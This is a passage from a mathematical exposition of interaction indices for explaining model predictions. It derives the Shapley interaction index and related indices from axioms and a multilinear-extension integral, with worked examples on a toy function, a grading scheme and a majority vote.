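A list of 2^n coefficients is manageable only if most of them are close to zero. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in three models with about twenty features each: one that diagnosed breast cancer, one that rated sentiment and one that answered multiple-choice questions. A few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients were enough to reproduce each model's outputs almost exactly, and most of the important ones belonged to small groups of features. For the sentiment model, in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the coefficients of "never" and "fails" were each negative, while the coefficient of the pair was large and positive.

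Some model architectures guarantee that certain Möbius coefficients are zero. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, study networks that classify molecules by passing information between neighbouring atoms. After a fixed number of steps, each atom's internal representation depends only on atoms within that many steps of it. If the network's final stage is linear, the output is a weighted sum of these representations, so a group of atoms has a coefficient of zero unless the whole group lies within that range of a single atom. For a molecule with 30 atoms, skipping the zero coefficients reduced the number of model evaluations from about a billion to 7,693, with no loss of accuracy. A nonlinear final stage removes the guarantee, and such a network did produce interactions between distant atoms.

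The remaining coefficients can belong to large groups. In a molecule containing a benzene ring, Muschalik and colleagues found that the largest positive coefficient belonged to the group of all six carbon atoms in the ring. A search limited to pairs or triples would have missed this coefficient.

Other recent measurements of sparsity use related quantities, and their results do not carry over directly. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, describe a model's outputs with AND terms, which contribute when all of their features are present, like unanimity games, and OR terms, which contribute when at least one is. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives the formulas for one version of this method. This version splits v into two parts, then uses the Möbius coefficients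 of the first as AND terms and the co-Möbius coefficients of the second, up to sign, as OR terms.

Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a three-dimensional shape classifier. With ten features there are 2,048 possible terms, and the average number with a substantial effect ranged from about 10 to 79 across the models. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs for every combination of present and absent features with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

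These results show that the models have short descriptions. There are twice as many terms as outputs, so many fits are possible, and the procedure looks for one whose terms have the smallest total size. The plain Möbius coefficients of the same models could be much less sparse, as they are for the function in which any one feature suffices.

There is also a theoretical argument for sparse Möbius coefficients. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier proof that most of them are negligible under three conditions, including that all coefficients above some order are zero and that the average output rises as more features become present. The first of these assumes some of the sparsity a reader might want the theorem to establish, so it needs checking for each model.

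Several researchers have switched to Fourier coefficients, which compare a model's average output when an even number of a group's features are present with its average when an odd number are. Unlike a Möbius coefficient, each Fourier coefficient uses all 2^n values of v. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) explain in *SPEX* that the 2024 algorithm for finding sparse Möbius coefficients failed in practice because the Möbius transform amplified noise. Katar calculates that, with sixteen features, the Möbius transform can magnify a relative error about 4.9 million times in the worst case, while the Fourier transform does not magnify it at all.

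*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of a much fuller approximation on film reviews of 256 to 512 words. When a large group of features had a large coefficient, the groups formed by removing one feature usually did too. We can infer little about Möbius coefficients from this pattern, because a single unanimity game also produces it. For example, the term 12·x1x2x3x4 has one nonzero Möbius coefficient but sixteen Fourier coefficients, all of size 0.75.

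Katar's measurements suggest that an explanation limited to single words and pairs would often be incomplete. Six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters rated the sentiment of 24 twelve-word sentences, each with all 4,096 combinations of words present or absent. In Fourier terms, single words accounted for 51–68% of the variation in output, depending on the model, pairs for 17–23%, and groups of three or more words for 14–27%.

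### What the coefficients leave out

Reporting every coefficient is impractical for most models, but dropping the higher orders leaves coefficients that no longer add up to the output. An explanation of F that stopped at pairs would list 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, which add up to 6, omitting the other 12, or two thirds of the output.

Each coefficient m(S) also covers only contexts in which every feature outside S is absent, since it uses only the values of S and its subsets. In F, the coefficient for features 3 and 4 is 0, although they have a joint effect when features 1 and 2 are present. In the full list, only the coefficient for all four features reflects that effect. In a language model, the coefficient for two words comes entirely from inputs in which every other word is missing, and these may look nothing like the text the model normally handles.

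The co-Möbius coefficient, by contrast, covers only the case where every other feature is present. A score that reflects the contexts in between must include them in an average, which requires a weight for each context size.

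## Deriving the size weights from axioms and orderings

We can derive the weights without assuming a formula by listing conditions that an interaction score should meet and working out which formulas remain as each condition is applied. Roubens and Grabisch (1999) did this in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, using conditions carried over from the Shapley value, and Fujimoto and colleagues later changed some of them. The discrete derivative follows from the basic conditions, although it doesn't appear in any of them.

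Below, I(v,S) is the score of a nonempty group S in the set function v, and v(no features) is zero.

### Linearity and the dummy axiom

With v(no features) at zero, a set function on four features is a list of fifteen numbers. Linearity requires a score to multiply each number by a constant and add up the results:

I(v,S) = Σ_T a(S,T) · v(T).

Here T runs over every nonempty set of features, whether or not it overlaps S. This excludes rules such as scoring a pair by its largest joint effect in any context, but the constants can still take any value. With fifteen groups to score, there are 15 × 15 = 225 constants.

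For single features, the dummy axiom is the same as for the Shapley value. For larger groups, it requires a score of zero whenever the group contains a feature that adds the same amount to every context. To see how this constrains the constants, take a member i of S and a nonempty set T without i. Consider the set function that equals 1 on T and on T ∪ {i}, and 0 on every other set. Feature i never changes the output of this function, so S must score zero. The linear formula gives S a score of a(S,T) + a(S,T ∪ {i}), so the two constants must be equal in size and opposite in sign.

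For S = {1,2}, this rule links the constants on {3}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}. Writing p for the constant on {1,2,3}, the constants on {1,3} and {2,3} must be −p, and the constant on {3} must be p. These four terms of the score are then

p · [v({1,2,3}) − v({1,3}) − v({2,3}) + v({3})],

which is p times the pair's discrete derivative in the context {3}. The same thing happens in every other context. In the empty context one of the four values is v(no features), which is zero, so we can give it whatever constant completes the pattern.

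In general, each member of S missing from a set reverses the sign once, which is the sign rule of the discrete derivative. Every score that satisfies linearity and the dummy axiom therefore has the form

I(v,S) = Σ_T p(S,T) · Δ_S v(T),

where T now runs only over contexts, the sets that share no member with S. For the pair {1,2}, fifteen constants have become four weights, one for each context.

### Symmetry

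The symmetry axiom requires scores to stay the same when the features are relabelled. Swapping the labels of features 3 and 4 turns the context {3} into {4} and leaves the pair {1,2} unchanged, so the two contexts must have the same weight for that pair. Relabelling can turn any group and context into any other group and context of the same sizes, so the weight can depend only on the two sizes, and p(S,T) becomes the size weight p(s,t).

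This restriction rules out giving extra weight to contexts that resemble real inputs, such as runs of neighbouring words in a sentence, so a set of scattered words counts as much as a coherent phrase of the same length.

### Fixing the scale

For single features, the dummy axiom also requires the weights to sum to 1. The unanimity game of feature i equals 1 when i is present and 0 otherwise, so i adds 1 to every context and its score is the sum of its weights. The axiom requires this score to be 1.

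Linearity, dummy and symmetry don't fix the scale of the scores for groups of two or more features. For these groups, the dummy axiom only requires certain scores to be zero, and they stay zero when multiplied by a constant. If a score satisfies all three axioms, it therefore still satisfies them after its values for all such groups are multiplied by the same constant. The pair {1,2} in F could score 6, 12 or −600 under these axioms.

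Published scores use different scales. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) studies an "Intersection Shapley value" that divides each Möbius coefficient m(Q) by the size of Q and sums the results over all sets Q containing the group. For a single feature, this is the Shapley value. For a group of size s, the weights on the group's joint effects add up to 1/s. The pair {1,2} in F therefore scores 2/2 + 12/4 = 4, which is half of a weighted average of its joint effects.

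Fujimoto and colleagues fix the scale with a condition on partnerships, which are groups that change the output only when all their members are present. A dummy partnership is one that adds the same amount to every context. Their dummy-partnership axiom requires such a group to score the amount it adds, and any larger group containing it to score zero.

The unanimity game u_S is all we need to test. The group S adds 1 to every context and no incomplete part of it adds anything, so S must score 1. Its discrete derivative is also 1 in every context, so its score is the sum of all the weights. With C(n−s,t) contexts of size t, this means

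Σ_{t=0}^{n−s} C(n−s,t) · p(s,t) = 1.

For a pair among four features, the equation is p(2,0) + 2·p(2,1) + p(2,2) = 1. The Intersection Shapley value does not satisfy this condition for any group S of two or more features, because it assigns S a value of 1/s rather than 1 in u_S, where s is the size of S.

The equation still allows negative weights. The weights 1, −1/2 and 1 for context sizes 0, 1 and 2 satisfy it, since 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With these weights, a pair whose only joint effect is +1 in the context {3} would score −1/2. Fujimoto and colleagues exclude such cases with monotonicity axioms, which require that if no group of up to k features has a negative joint effect in any context, none of these groups has a negative score.

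Fujimoto and colleagues' proof builds a set function for each group S and context T. In it, S has a joint effect of 1 in T and 0 in every other context, and no group the size of S or smaller has a negative joint effect in any context. The score of S then equals the weight on T, so the monotonicity axioms rule out a negative weight. These axioms also let the proof start from additivity, which covers only sums. Additivity already handles rational multiples of a set function, and the monotonicity axioms extend it to all real multiples by bounding each one between rational multiples.

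### How much freedom remains

For four features, we can count the free numbers left after each axiom.

| Axioms imposed | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| Linearity | 225 |
| Linearity and dummy | 61 |
| Linearity, dummy and symmetry | 9 |
| Linearity, dummy, symmetry and dummy partnership | 6 |

With four features, the dummy axiom leaves 65 weights, one for each combination of a group and a context, and the weights for each single feature must add up to 1. Symmetry reduces these to ten size weights and one such equation. The dummy-partnership axiom raises the number of equations to four, one for each group size. The monotonicity axioms limit the range of the remaining weights but don't reduce their number.

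The scores that satisfy all these axioms are weighted averages of joint effects, with non-negative weights that depend only on subset size. Game theorists call them cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) takes a sampling technique that reuses each model evaluation for many scores and adapts it to these indices.

Many weightings qualify. The Möbius coefficient puts all the weight on the empty context, the co-Möbius coefficient puts it all on the largest one, and the Banzhaf interaction index weights every context equally. The joint effects of features 1 and 2 in F are 2, 2, 2 and 14, so their score can be anything from 2 to 14, depending on the weighting.

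Adding efficiency for single features fixes three of the six free numbers, because it makes their scores the Shapley values. The two numbers for pairs and the one for triples remain free, since none of the axioms so far relates different group sizes. A score could use Shapley values for single features, Möbius coefficients for pairs and co-Möbius coefficients for triples and still satisfy all of these axioms.

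### Drawing a context size, then a context

The Shapley value gives each context size the same total weight. Doing the same for groups produces the Shapley interaction index (SII). A group of size s leaves n − s features outside it, so its context can have any of n − s + 1 sizes, from 0 to n − s. Draw one of these sizes with equal chances, and then draw one of the C(n−s,t) contexts of that size with equal chances. As Grabisch and colleagues show, the SII is the expected joint effect of S in a context drawn this way. The chance of drawing a particular context of size t is

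p(s,t) = [1/(n−s+1)] · [1/C(n−s,t)] = t!(n−s−t)!/(n−s+1)!.

When s = 1, these are the two forms of the Shapley weight. When S contains every feature, the only context is the empty set, which has weight 1.

For four features, these are the weights on a single context:

| Size of group | Context size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | – |
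| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| 4 | 1 | – | – | – |

A pair has one context of size 0, two of size 1 and one of size 2, so its weights add up to 1/3 + 2/6 + 1/3 = 1. The pair {1,2} in F scores

2/3 + 2/6 + 2/6 + 14/3 = 6.

This is easier to compute by averaging within each size first. The means for sizes 0, 1 and 2 are 2, 2 and 14, and their average is (2 + 2 + 14)/3 = 6. The same method gives the SII of every group in F.

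| Group in F | Mean joint effect at each context size | SII |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 or feature 2 | 1, 5/3, 7/3, 15 | 5 |
| Feature 3 or feature 4 | 1, 1, 1, 13 | 4 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 2, 2, 14 | 6 |
| Any other pair | 0, 0, 12 | 4 |
| Any three features | 0, 12 | 6 |
| All four features | 12 | 12 |

The four single-feature scores already add up to the full output of 18, so the SII as a whole is not efficient. Features 3 and 4 now get a positive interaction score, although their Möbius coefficient is 0.

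### Fusing the group into one player

The same weights come from random orderings if the whole group S arrives at once. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe the procedure in a footnote. They fuse S into one artificial player, put the players in random order and measure the joint effect of S given the players that came before it.

Fusing s features into one player leaves n − s + 1 players. We then count orderings as for the Shapley value, with n − s + 1 in place of n. The chance that exactly the t features in T arrive before the fused player is t!(n−s−t)!/(n−s+1)!, which is the SII weight.

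With features 1 and 2 fused in F, there are three players and six orderings.

| Order of arrival | Context of the fused pair | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, 3, 4 | ∅ | 2 |
| {1,2}, 4, 3 | ∅ | 2 |
| 3, {1,2}, 4 | {3} | 2 |
| 4, {1,2}, 3 | {4} | 2 |
| 3, 4, {1,2} | {3,4} | 14 |
| 4, 3, {1,2} | {3,4} | 14 |

The joint effects add up to 36, and their average is 6.

Orderings also give the SII directly from Möbius coefficients. In the unanimity game u_R, a group S inside R has a joint effect of 1 if the rest of R is already present and 0 otherwise. The fused player must therefore arrive after the other r − s members of R. Each of these r − s + 1 players is equally likely to come last, so S scores 1/(r−s+1). By linearity,

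I(v,S) = Σ_{R⊇S} m(R)/(r−s+1),

a formula that Grabisch and colleagues also use. For features 1 and 2 in F, it gives 2/1 + 12/3 = 6.

Random orderings don't require the group to be fused, though. Suppose all four features arrive separately in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. Feature 3 arrives between the two members of the pair, so the definition has to specify whether it belongs to the context. Marichal and Roubens, in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, count every outside feature that arrives before the last member of the group. This produces the chaining interaction index, which satisfies every axiom listed so far but has different weights for groups of two or more.

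### The recursive axiom

Another way to connect group sizes is to define the interaction of i and j by how much feature j changes the Shapley value of feature i. This requires two smaller set functions on the n − 1 features other than j. In one of them, j is always present, and in the other it is always absent:

- v⁺(T) = v(T ∪ {j}) − v({j});
- v⁻(T) = v(T).

Subtracting v({j}) makes v⁺ start at zero. For pairs, the recursive axiom of Roubens and Grabisch requires that

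I(v,{i,j}) = φ_i(v⁺) − φ_i(v⁻).

Both set functions have n − 1 features, so the Shapley value gives each context T the weight t!(n−2−t)!/(n−1)! in both cases. The contexts are also the same, namely all sets without i and j. The marginal contribution of i to T is v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {j}) in v⁺, where the two copies of v({j}) cancel. In v⁻ it is v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T). Subtracting one from the other in each context gives

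I(v,{i,j}) = Σ_T [t!(n−2−t)!/(n−1)!] · Δ_ij v(T),

which is the SII formula for s = 2.

When feature 2 is fixed as present in F and the 1 it adds alone is subtracted, the function is 3x1 + x3 + x4 + 12·x1x3x4. Feature 1 gets 3 from the first term and 4, a third of the 12, from the last, so its Shapley value is 7. Without feature 2, the function is x1 + x3 + x4 and the Shapley value of feature 1 is 1, so the difference is 6.

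For larger groups, the axiom repeats the step. If j is any member of S and R is the rest of S, then

I(v,S) = I(v⁺,R) − I(v⁻,R).

Suppose the SII formula holds for all groups of size s − 1, whatever the number of features. Both v⁺ and v⁻ have n − 1 features, and R has s − 1 members. The number of features outside the group is (n−1) − (s−1) = n − s, the same as before. The formula therefore gives each context T the weight t!(n−s−t)!/(n−s+1)! in both set functions. What remains in each context is

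Δ_R v(T ∪ {j}) − Δ_R v(T) = Δ_S v(T),

by the recursion that defines the discrete derivative. The subtracted constant v({j}) has no effect because it cancels out of any alternating sum over a nonempty group. The formula then holds for groups of size s, and by induction for groups of every size. The result doesn't depend on which member plays the part of j.

For the triple of features 1, 2 and 3 in F, j can be feature 3. When feature 3 is present, the joint effect of features 1 and 2 is 2 if feature 4 is absent and 14 if it is present, so the pair's score is 8. When feature 3 is absent, the joint effect is 2 with or without feature 4, so the pair's score is 2. The triple's score is 8 − 2 = 6, as in the table above.

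Roubens and Grabisch also give an equivalent form of the axiom. For pairs, Grabisch and Labreuche explain it as comparing the two players taken together with each player in the other's absence. Fusing features 1 and 2 in F gives the function 4y + x3 + x4 + 12·y·x3x4, where y is 1 if the fused player is present. The Shapley value of that player is 4 + 12/3 = 8. Features 1 and 2 each have a Shapley value of 1 when the other is absent, which leaves 8 − 1 − 1 = 6 that neither feature accounts for on its own.

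Applying the recursion repeatedly turns the score of any group S into an alternating sum of Shapley values, with one term for each nonempty subset A of S. Each term is the Shapley value of A when A is fused into one player and the rest of S is removed. The term is added if the number of players removed is even and subtracted if it is odd. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) proves this for games in which players can choose among several levels of participation. Ordinary set functions are the case with two levels.

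For features 1, 2 and 3 in F, the three fused have a value of 5 + 12/2 = 11. The pair {1,2} has a value of 4 when feature 3 is absent, the other two pairs each have a value of 2, and each single feature has a value of 1. The score is 11 − (4 + 2 + 2) + (1 + 1 + 1) = 6. The SII thus has the same structure as the discrete derivative, but uses Shapley values of fused groups instead of raw outputs.

### The objection to recursion

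Fujimoto and colleagues observe that the recursive axiom determines the scores of all larger groups from those of single features, so linearity, dummy and symmetry are needed only for the single-feature scores. Starting from Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values gives the Banzhaf interaction index. Fujimoto and colleagues call the axiom technical and "tailor-made". Gevaert and Saeys report the criticism that its only purpose is to make the result unique, and *Faith-Shap* adds that this uniqueness may require giving up other properties, including efficiency across groups.

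The objection is weaker for pairs than for larger groups. A user of the scores might well want to know how one feature's Shapley value changes when another feature becomes available. For triples, the axiom uses the difference between two pair scores, which is hard to judge without already accepting how the pairs are scored. At that point the axiom is closer to a definition than to a condition someone could accept or reject by itself.

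The axiom also relies on v being defined for every subset. *Interaction indices for games on combinatorial structures with forbidden coalitions* (2011) considers games in which some groups of players cannot form. In these games, the Shapley value and the recursion together are not enough to determine the index.

### The reduced-partnership axiom

Fujimoto and colleagues replace recursion with reduced partnership consistency, an axiom that applies only to partnerships. A partnership behaves like one player because its joint effect equals its total contribution. The axiom requires the partnership's interaction score to equal the score it would get if its members were merged into a single feature.

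A condition about partnerships determines the score of every group, even though partnerships are rare in real models. This is because every set function is a weighted sum of unanimity games u_R, and any nonempty group S inside R is a partnership in u_R. Fusing S leaves a unanimity game of r − s + 1 players. If single features get Shapley values, the fused player scores 1/(r−s+1), and the axiom gives the same score to S. If S is not inside R, some member of S has no effect and the dummy axiom sets the score to zero. Linearity then extends these scores to every v, and the result is the SII.

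We can therefore score the pair of features 1 and 2 in F one term at a time. In 12·x1x2x3x4 they are a partnership, and the fused player shares the 12 equally with features 3 and 4 and gets 4. In 2·x1x2 the fused player gets the whole 2. Each remaining term depends on only one feature and contributes 0 to the pair's score. The total is again 6.

The axiom requires the weight p(s,t) with n features to equal p(1,t) with n − s + 1 features. Fujimoto and colleagues prove this by comparing the two scores in unanimity games. In the unanimity game of all n features, S makes a difference only when every outside feature is present, so the weights on the largest context must be equal. Smaller unanimity games then show the same for each smaller context in turn. Grabisch and Labreuche derive the same rule from the recursion axiom, and Fujimoto and colleagues show that the two axioms are equivalent when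 linearity, symmetry and the dummy-partnership axiom hold.

The replacement therefore changes the justification for the index but not the index itself. It is an improvement because we can judge the new axiom without knowing how to score smaller groups. But the axiom still relies on the choice to count a partnership as one player when it shares credit with others. Fujimoto (2002) had already characterised the Shapley, Banzhaf and chaining indices using different pairs from a set of three axioms. One is an earlier form of the reduced-partnership axiom. Another, about how a partnership's score relates to its members' scores, leads to the chaining index when combined with efficiency. A reader who finds this axiom as natural as the reduced-partnership axiom has no reason to prefer the SII.

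### From Owen's pair index to groups of any size

The index for pairs is much older than these axioms. It appeared in Owen's *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (1972), a paper mainly about extending a game from the corners of a cube, where each player is either in or out, to the points in between. Owen gave a context of size t the weight [1/(n−1)] · [1/C(n−2,t)], which is the SII weight for s = 2.

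Toshiaki Murofushi and S. Soneda arrived at the same formula in a 1993 Japanese symposium paper on decisions with several criteria. According to Marichal and Roubens, Murofushi and Soneda borrowed from multiattribute utility theory, which combines a person's preferences on separate criteria into one overall preference. They interpreted the index as a kind of average of the value added by putting two criteria together.

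Since the mid-1980s, Japanese researchers had been rating wood quality, printed colour images and loudspeakers with fuzzy measures, which are set functions that give a weight to every combination of criteria. They had a practical reason to want a way to measure interaction because, as Grabisch recounts in *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making*, this work lacked a precise definition of "interaction" or "synergy".

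Grabisch illustrates the problem with a school that grades students in mathematics, physics and literature. The school wants to avoid rewarding the same talent twice, since students who are good at mathematics are usually good at physics. It also wants to favour students who are good at both science and literature. It therefore gives these weights to the combinations of subjects:

| Subjects | Weight |
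|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.45 |
| Physics | 0.45 |
| Literature | 0.3 |
| Mathematics and physics | 0.5 |
| Mathematics and literature | 0.9 |
| Physics and literature | 0.9 |
| All three | 1 |

Under an ordinary weighted average, a student with marks of 18, 16 and 10 out of 20 beats one with 14, 15 and 15, by 15.25 to 14.62. With the weights above and an averaging rule called the Choquet integral, the student with the more balanced marks wins by 14.9 to 13.9.

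The SII shows how far the weights reflect what the school wanted. With three subjects, each pair has two contexts, each weighted 1/2. Mathematics and physics have a joint effect of 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.4 without literature and 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.3 = −0.5 with it, so they score −0.45. Mathematics and literature have a joint effect of 0.15 without physics and 0.05 with it, so they score 0.1. Physics and literature also score 0.1. The signs match the school's intentions, but the penalty for overlap is more than four times as large as either bonus for balance.

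Grabisch published the extension of the index to larger groups in 1997, and Roubens and Grabisch published their axioms in 1999. Machine learning researchers took the index from this work. For example, *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) credits it to Murofushi and Soneda and to Grabisch.

Some printed versions of the formula are wrong, and F can be used to check them because its pair {1,2} should score 6. The formula that Gevaert and Saeys label the Shapley interaction index gives 8 because it is the chaining index formula. Marichal and Roubens at one point divide the Möbius coefficients by r + s − 1 instead of r − s + 1, which would give about 3.07, but they use the correct divisor later in the same paper.

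## One integral that generates and compares the size weights

The SII, the chaining index, the Banzhaf interaction index, the Möbius coefficient and the co-Möbius coefficient all average the same joint effects and differ only in how much weight they give each context size. One integral produces the weights of all five. In this integral, every feature outside the group is present with the same probability x, and each index corresponds to a different way of choosing x.

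### The multilinear extension

Owen's multilinear extension, g, lets each x_i be any number from 0 to 1 and treats it as the probability that feature i is present, independently of the others. The extension is the expected value of v:

g(x1, ..., xn) = Σ_S v(S) · Π_{i∈S} x_i · Π_{i∉S} (1 − x_i).

Because the features are independent, the probability that all of R is present is the product of the probabilities of its members. Writing v as a sum of unanimity games therefore gives

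g(x1, ..., xn) = Σ_R m(R) · Π_{i∈R} x_i.

A function written in presence variables, such as F, is its own extension. If each feature of F is present with probability 1/2, the expected output is 4/2 + 2/4 + 12/16 = 3.25, which is also the plain average of F's sixteen values.

The extension turns joint effects into ordinary derivatives. Since g is linear in each x_i, its slope in that direction is its value at x_i = 1 minus its value at x_i = 0, which is the expected marginal contribution of feature i. Differentiating once for each member of S gives the expected joint effect of S in a random context. For features 1 and 2 in F, the result is

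2 + 12·x3x4.

The 2 is always there, and the bonus of 12 counts only when features 3 and 4 are both present.

Now give every outside feature the same probability x. The chance that exactly the features in T are present is x^t (1−x)^(n−s−t), so the expected joint effect is

D_S(x) = Σ_T x^t (1−x)^(n−s−t) · Δ_S v(T).

This is a polynomial in x of degree at most n − s. It equals the Möbius coefficient at x = 0, where no outside features are present, and the co-Möbius coefficient at x = 1, where all of them are. For features 1 and 2 in F, it is 2 + 12x², which rises from 2 to 14.

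### Averaging over the probability

To get a single score from this polynomial, we can fix x or average over a range of values. Suppose we draw x at random, and let G_s(x) be the probability that the draw is at most x. The average is then a weighted sum of joint effects with the size weights

p(s,t) = ∫₀¹ x^t (1−x)^(n−s−t) dG_s(x).

For a smooth distribution, dG_s(x) means the density times dx. If x always takes one value, the integral is the integrand at that value. The subscript s indicates that the distribution can differ for each group size.

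When x is uniform, the weights follow from the beta integral,

∫₀¹ x^a (1−x)^b dx = a! b!/(a+b+1)!.

Setting a = t and b = n − s − t gives t!(n−s−t)!/(n−s+1)!, the SII weight.

Random arrival times explain why the integral equals the ratio of factorials. We treat S as a single player and give it and each outside feature an independent arrival time, uniform between 0 and 1. If S arrives at time x, each outside feature has already arrived with probability x. The integral is therefore the probability that exactly the features in T arrive before S, and counting orderings gave this same probability as a ratio of factorials.

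Fujimoto and colleagues prove that every cardinal-probabilistic index has exactly one such distribution for each group size. Their result requires the index to work for any number of features and to keep existing scores the same when we add a feature that never changes the output. Without this requirement, there may be no such distribution. With four features, for example, we could give a pair a weight of 1/2 on each of the two contexts of size 1 and 0 on the other two. These weights are non-negative and add up to 1, but no distribution produces them, because x(1−x) is never more than 1/4.

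The same weights fail with a fifth feature. If that feature never changes the output, each old context splits into two, one without it and one with it, whose weights must add up to the old weight. The zero weights on the smallest and largest old contexts force all the new weights to be zero, which contradicts the weight of 1/2 on the middle-sized old contexts.

The integral also simplifies the reduced-partnership axiom, which ties a group's weights to those of a single feature. The axiom then requires x to have the same distribution for every group size. The SII always uses the uniform distribution and the Banzhaf index always uses x = 1/2, so both satisfy the axiom.

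### The distribution behind each index

Two indices in the table require the user to choose an explanation order k, the largest group size that the explanation reports. They are the Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues and the Faith-Shap index, proposed in the paper *Faith-Shap*. Their entries apply only to groups of size k, so their scores for the pair {1,2} assume k = 2. Beta(a,b) is the distribution on [0,1] with density proportional to x^(a−1)(1−x)^(b−1) and mean a/(a+b).

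| Index | Distribution of x | Share of m(R) that S receives | Score of {1,2} in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | Always 0 | 1 if R = S, otherwise 0 | 2 |
| Shapley–Taylor, top order | Beta(1,s) | 1/C(r,s) | 4 |
| Banzhaf | Always 1/2 | 1/2^(r−s) | 5 |
| Faith-Shap, top order | Beta(s,s) | C(2s−1,s)/C(r+s−1,s) | 5.6 |
| SII | Uniform | 1/(r−s+1) | 6 |
| Chaining | Beta(s,1) | s/r | 8 |
| Co-Möbius | Always 1 | 1 | 14 |

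The chaining index counts every outside feature that arrives before the last member of S, so x is the latest of s uniform arrival times. All s members have arrived by time x with probability x^s, so x has density s·x^(s−1). Inserting this density into the integral gives the weight s(s+t−1)!(n−s−t)!/n!, which Marichal and Roubens obtain by counting chains of nested sets. The Shapley–Taylor index uses the arrival of the first member instead, so the density becomes s(1−x)^(s−1). When S has only one feature, the first and last members are the same, so both indices reduce to the Shapley value.

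The shares in the table come from differentiating one unanimity game at a time. If R contains S, the product of the x's in R becomes the product over the r − s members outside S. Setting these to a common x gives x^(r−s), so S receives the share

∫₀¹ x^(r−s) dG_s(x)

of the coefficient m(R). If R does not contain all of S, the derivative is zero and S receives nothing.

For features 1 and 2 in F, every index therefore gives 2 plus 12 times the mean of x². The mean is 1/3 for the SII, 1/4 for Banzhaf, 1/2 for chaining, 1/6 for Shapley–Taylor and 3/10 for Faith-Shap.

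The SII and the Banzhaf index both have an average x of 1/2, but they give different scores. Marichal and Mathonet (2010) explain the difference in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*. Averaging over one unknown probability shared by all features gives the SII, while averaging over a separate unknown probability for each feature gives the Banzhaf index. With a shared probability, features tend to be present or absent together, so features 3 and 4 are both present a third of the time, rather than a quarter as with separate probabilities. The bonus therefore adds 4 to the SII and 3 to the Banzhaf index.

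This difference grows with the number of features. For a pair among twenty features, the Banzhaf index puts about 90% of its weight on contexts of 6 to 12 features and only 1/262,144 on the empty context. The SII puts 37% on those mid-sized contexts and 1/19 on the empty one. If a model behaves unreliably on half-masked inputs, this affects the Banzhaf index much more than the SII.

The indices also differ in how quickly a subset's share of a larger group's Möbius coefficient falls as that group grows. In the benzene ring mentioned earlier, the largest coefficient belonged to a group of six carbon atoms. Each pair of those atoms would receive 1/3 of it under chaining, 1/5 under the SII, 1/7 under Faith-Shap, 1/15 under Shapley–Taylor and 1/16 under Banzhaf. A pair's score can therefore look small because the effect belongs to a large group and the index gives each pair little of it.

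The shares need not add up to 1 either. The bonus of 12 in F contributes to the scores of all six pairs, adding a total of 24 under the SII and 36 under chaining, but exactly 12 under Shapley–Taylor.

### When the weights decide the sign

So far, changing the weights has only changed the size of a positive score. When the joint effects differ in sign, the weights can also determine whether the score is positive or negative.

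Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a majority vote among three players. Any two of them have an expected joint effect of 1 − 2x, where x is the probability that the third votes in favour. The two need each other to win if the third votes against, but if the third votes in favour, either one is enough, so they are substitutes.

In a vote among five players, a proposal passes with three or more votes in favour. Let v be 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise. A pair's joint effect depends on how many of the other three players vote in favour:

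- With none, even both members of the pair cannot pass the proposal, so the joint effect is 0.
- With one, both members are needed, so it is +1.
- With two, either member is enough, so it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.
- With three, the proposal has already passed, so it is 0.

The pair's score is therefore the size mass on contexts of size 1 minus the size mass on contexts of size 2.

| Index | Mass on size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Score of a pair |
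|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| SII | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chaining | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The voters appear complementary under Shapley–Taylor and redundant under chaining. Shapley–Taylor gives more weight to small contexts, where the voters need each other, and chaining gives more weight to large ones, where they can replace each other. The three zeros come from cancellation and don't mean that the voters act independently, because they interact in six of the eight contexts (the three of size 1 and the three of size 2).

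### Why the middle sizes cancel in the SII

The zero under the SII is an instance of a more general result. Suppose v(S) depends only on how many features S contains, and write f(j) for its value on any set of size j. Let d(j) = f(j+1) − f(j) be the marginal contribution of the next feature. In a context of size t, a pair's joint effect is

f(t+2) − 2f(t+1) + f(t) = d(t+1) − d(t).

The SII gives each of the n − 1 context sizes the same mass, so the pair scores

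[1/(n−1)] · Σ_{t=0}^{n−2} [d(t+1) − d(t)] = [d(n−1) − d(0)]/(n−1).

Each intermediate d appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and leaves only the marginal contributions of the last and first features to arrive.

We can test this by changing the number of votes that the proposal needs.

| Votes needed out of five | SII | Banzhaf | Chaining | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
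|---|---|---|---|---|---|
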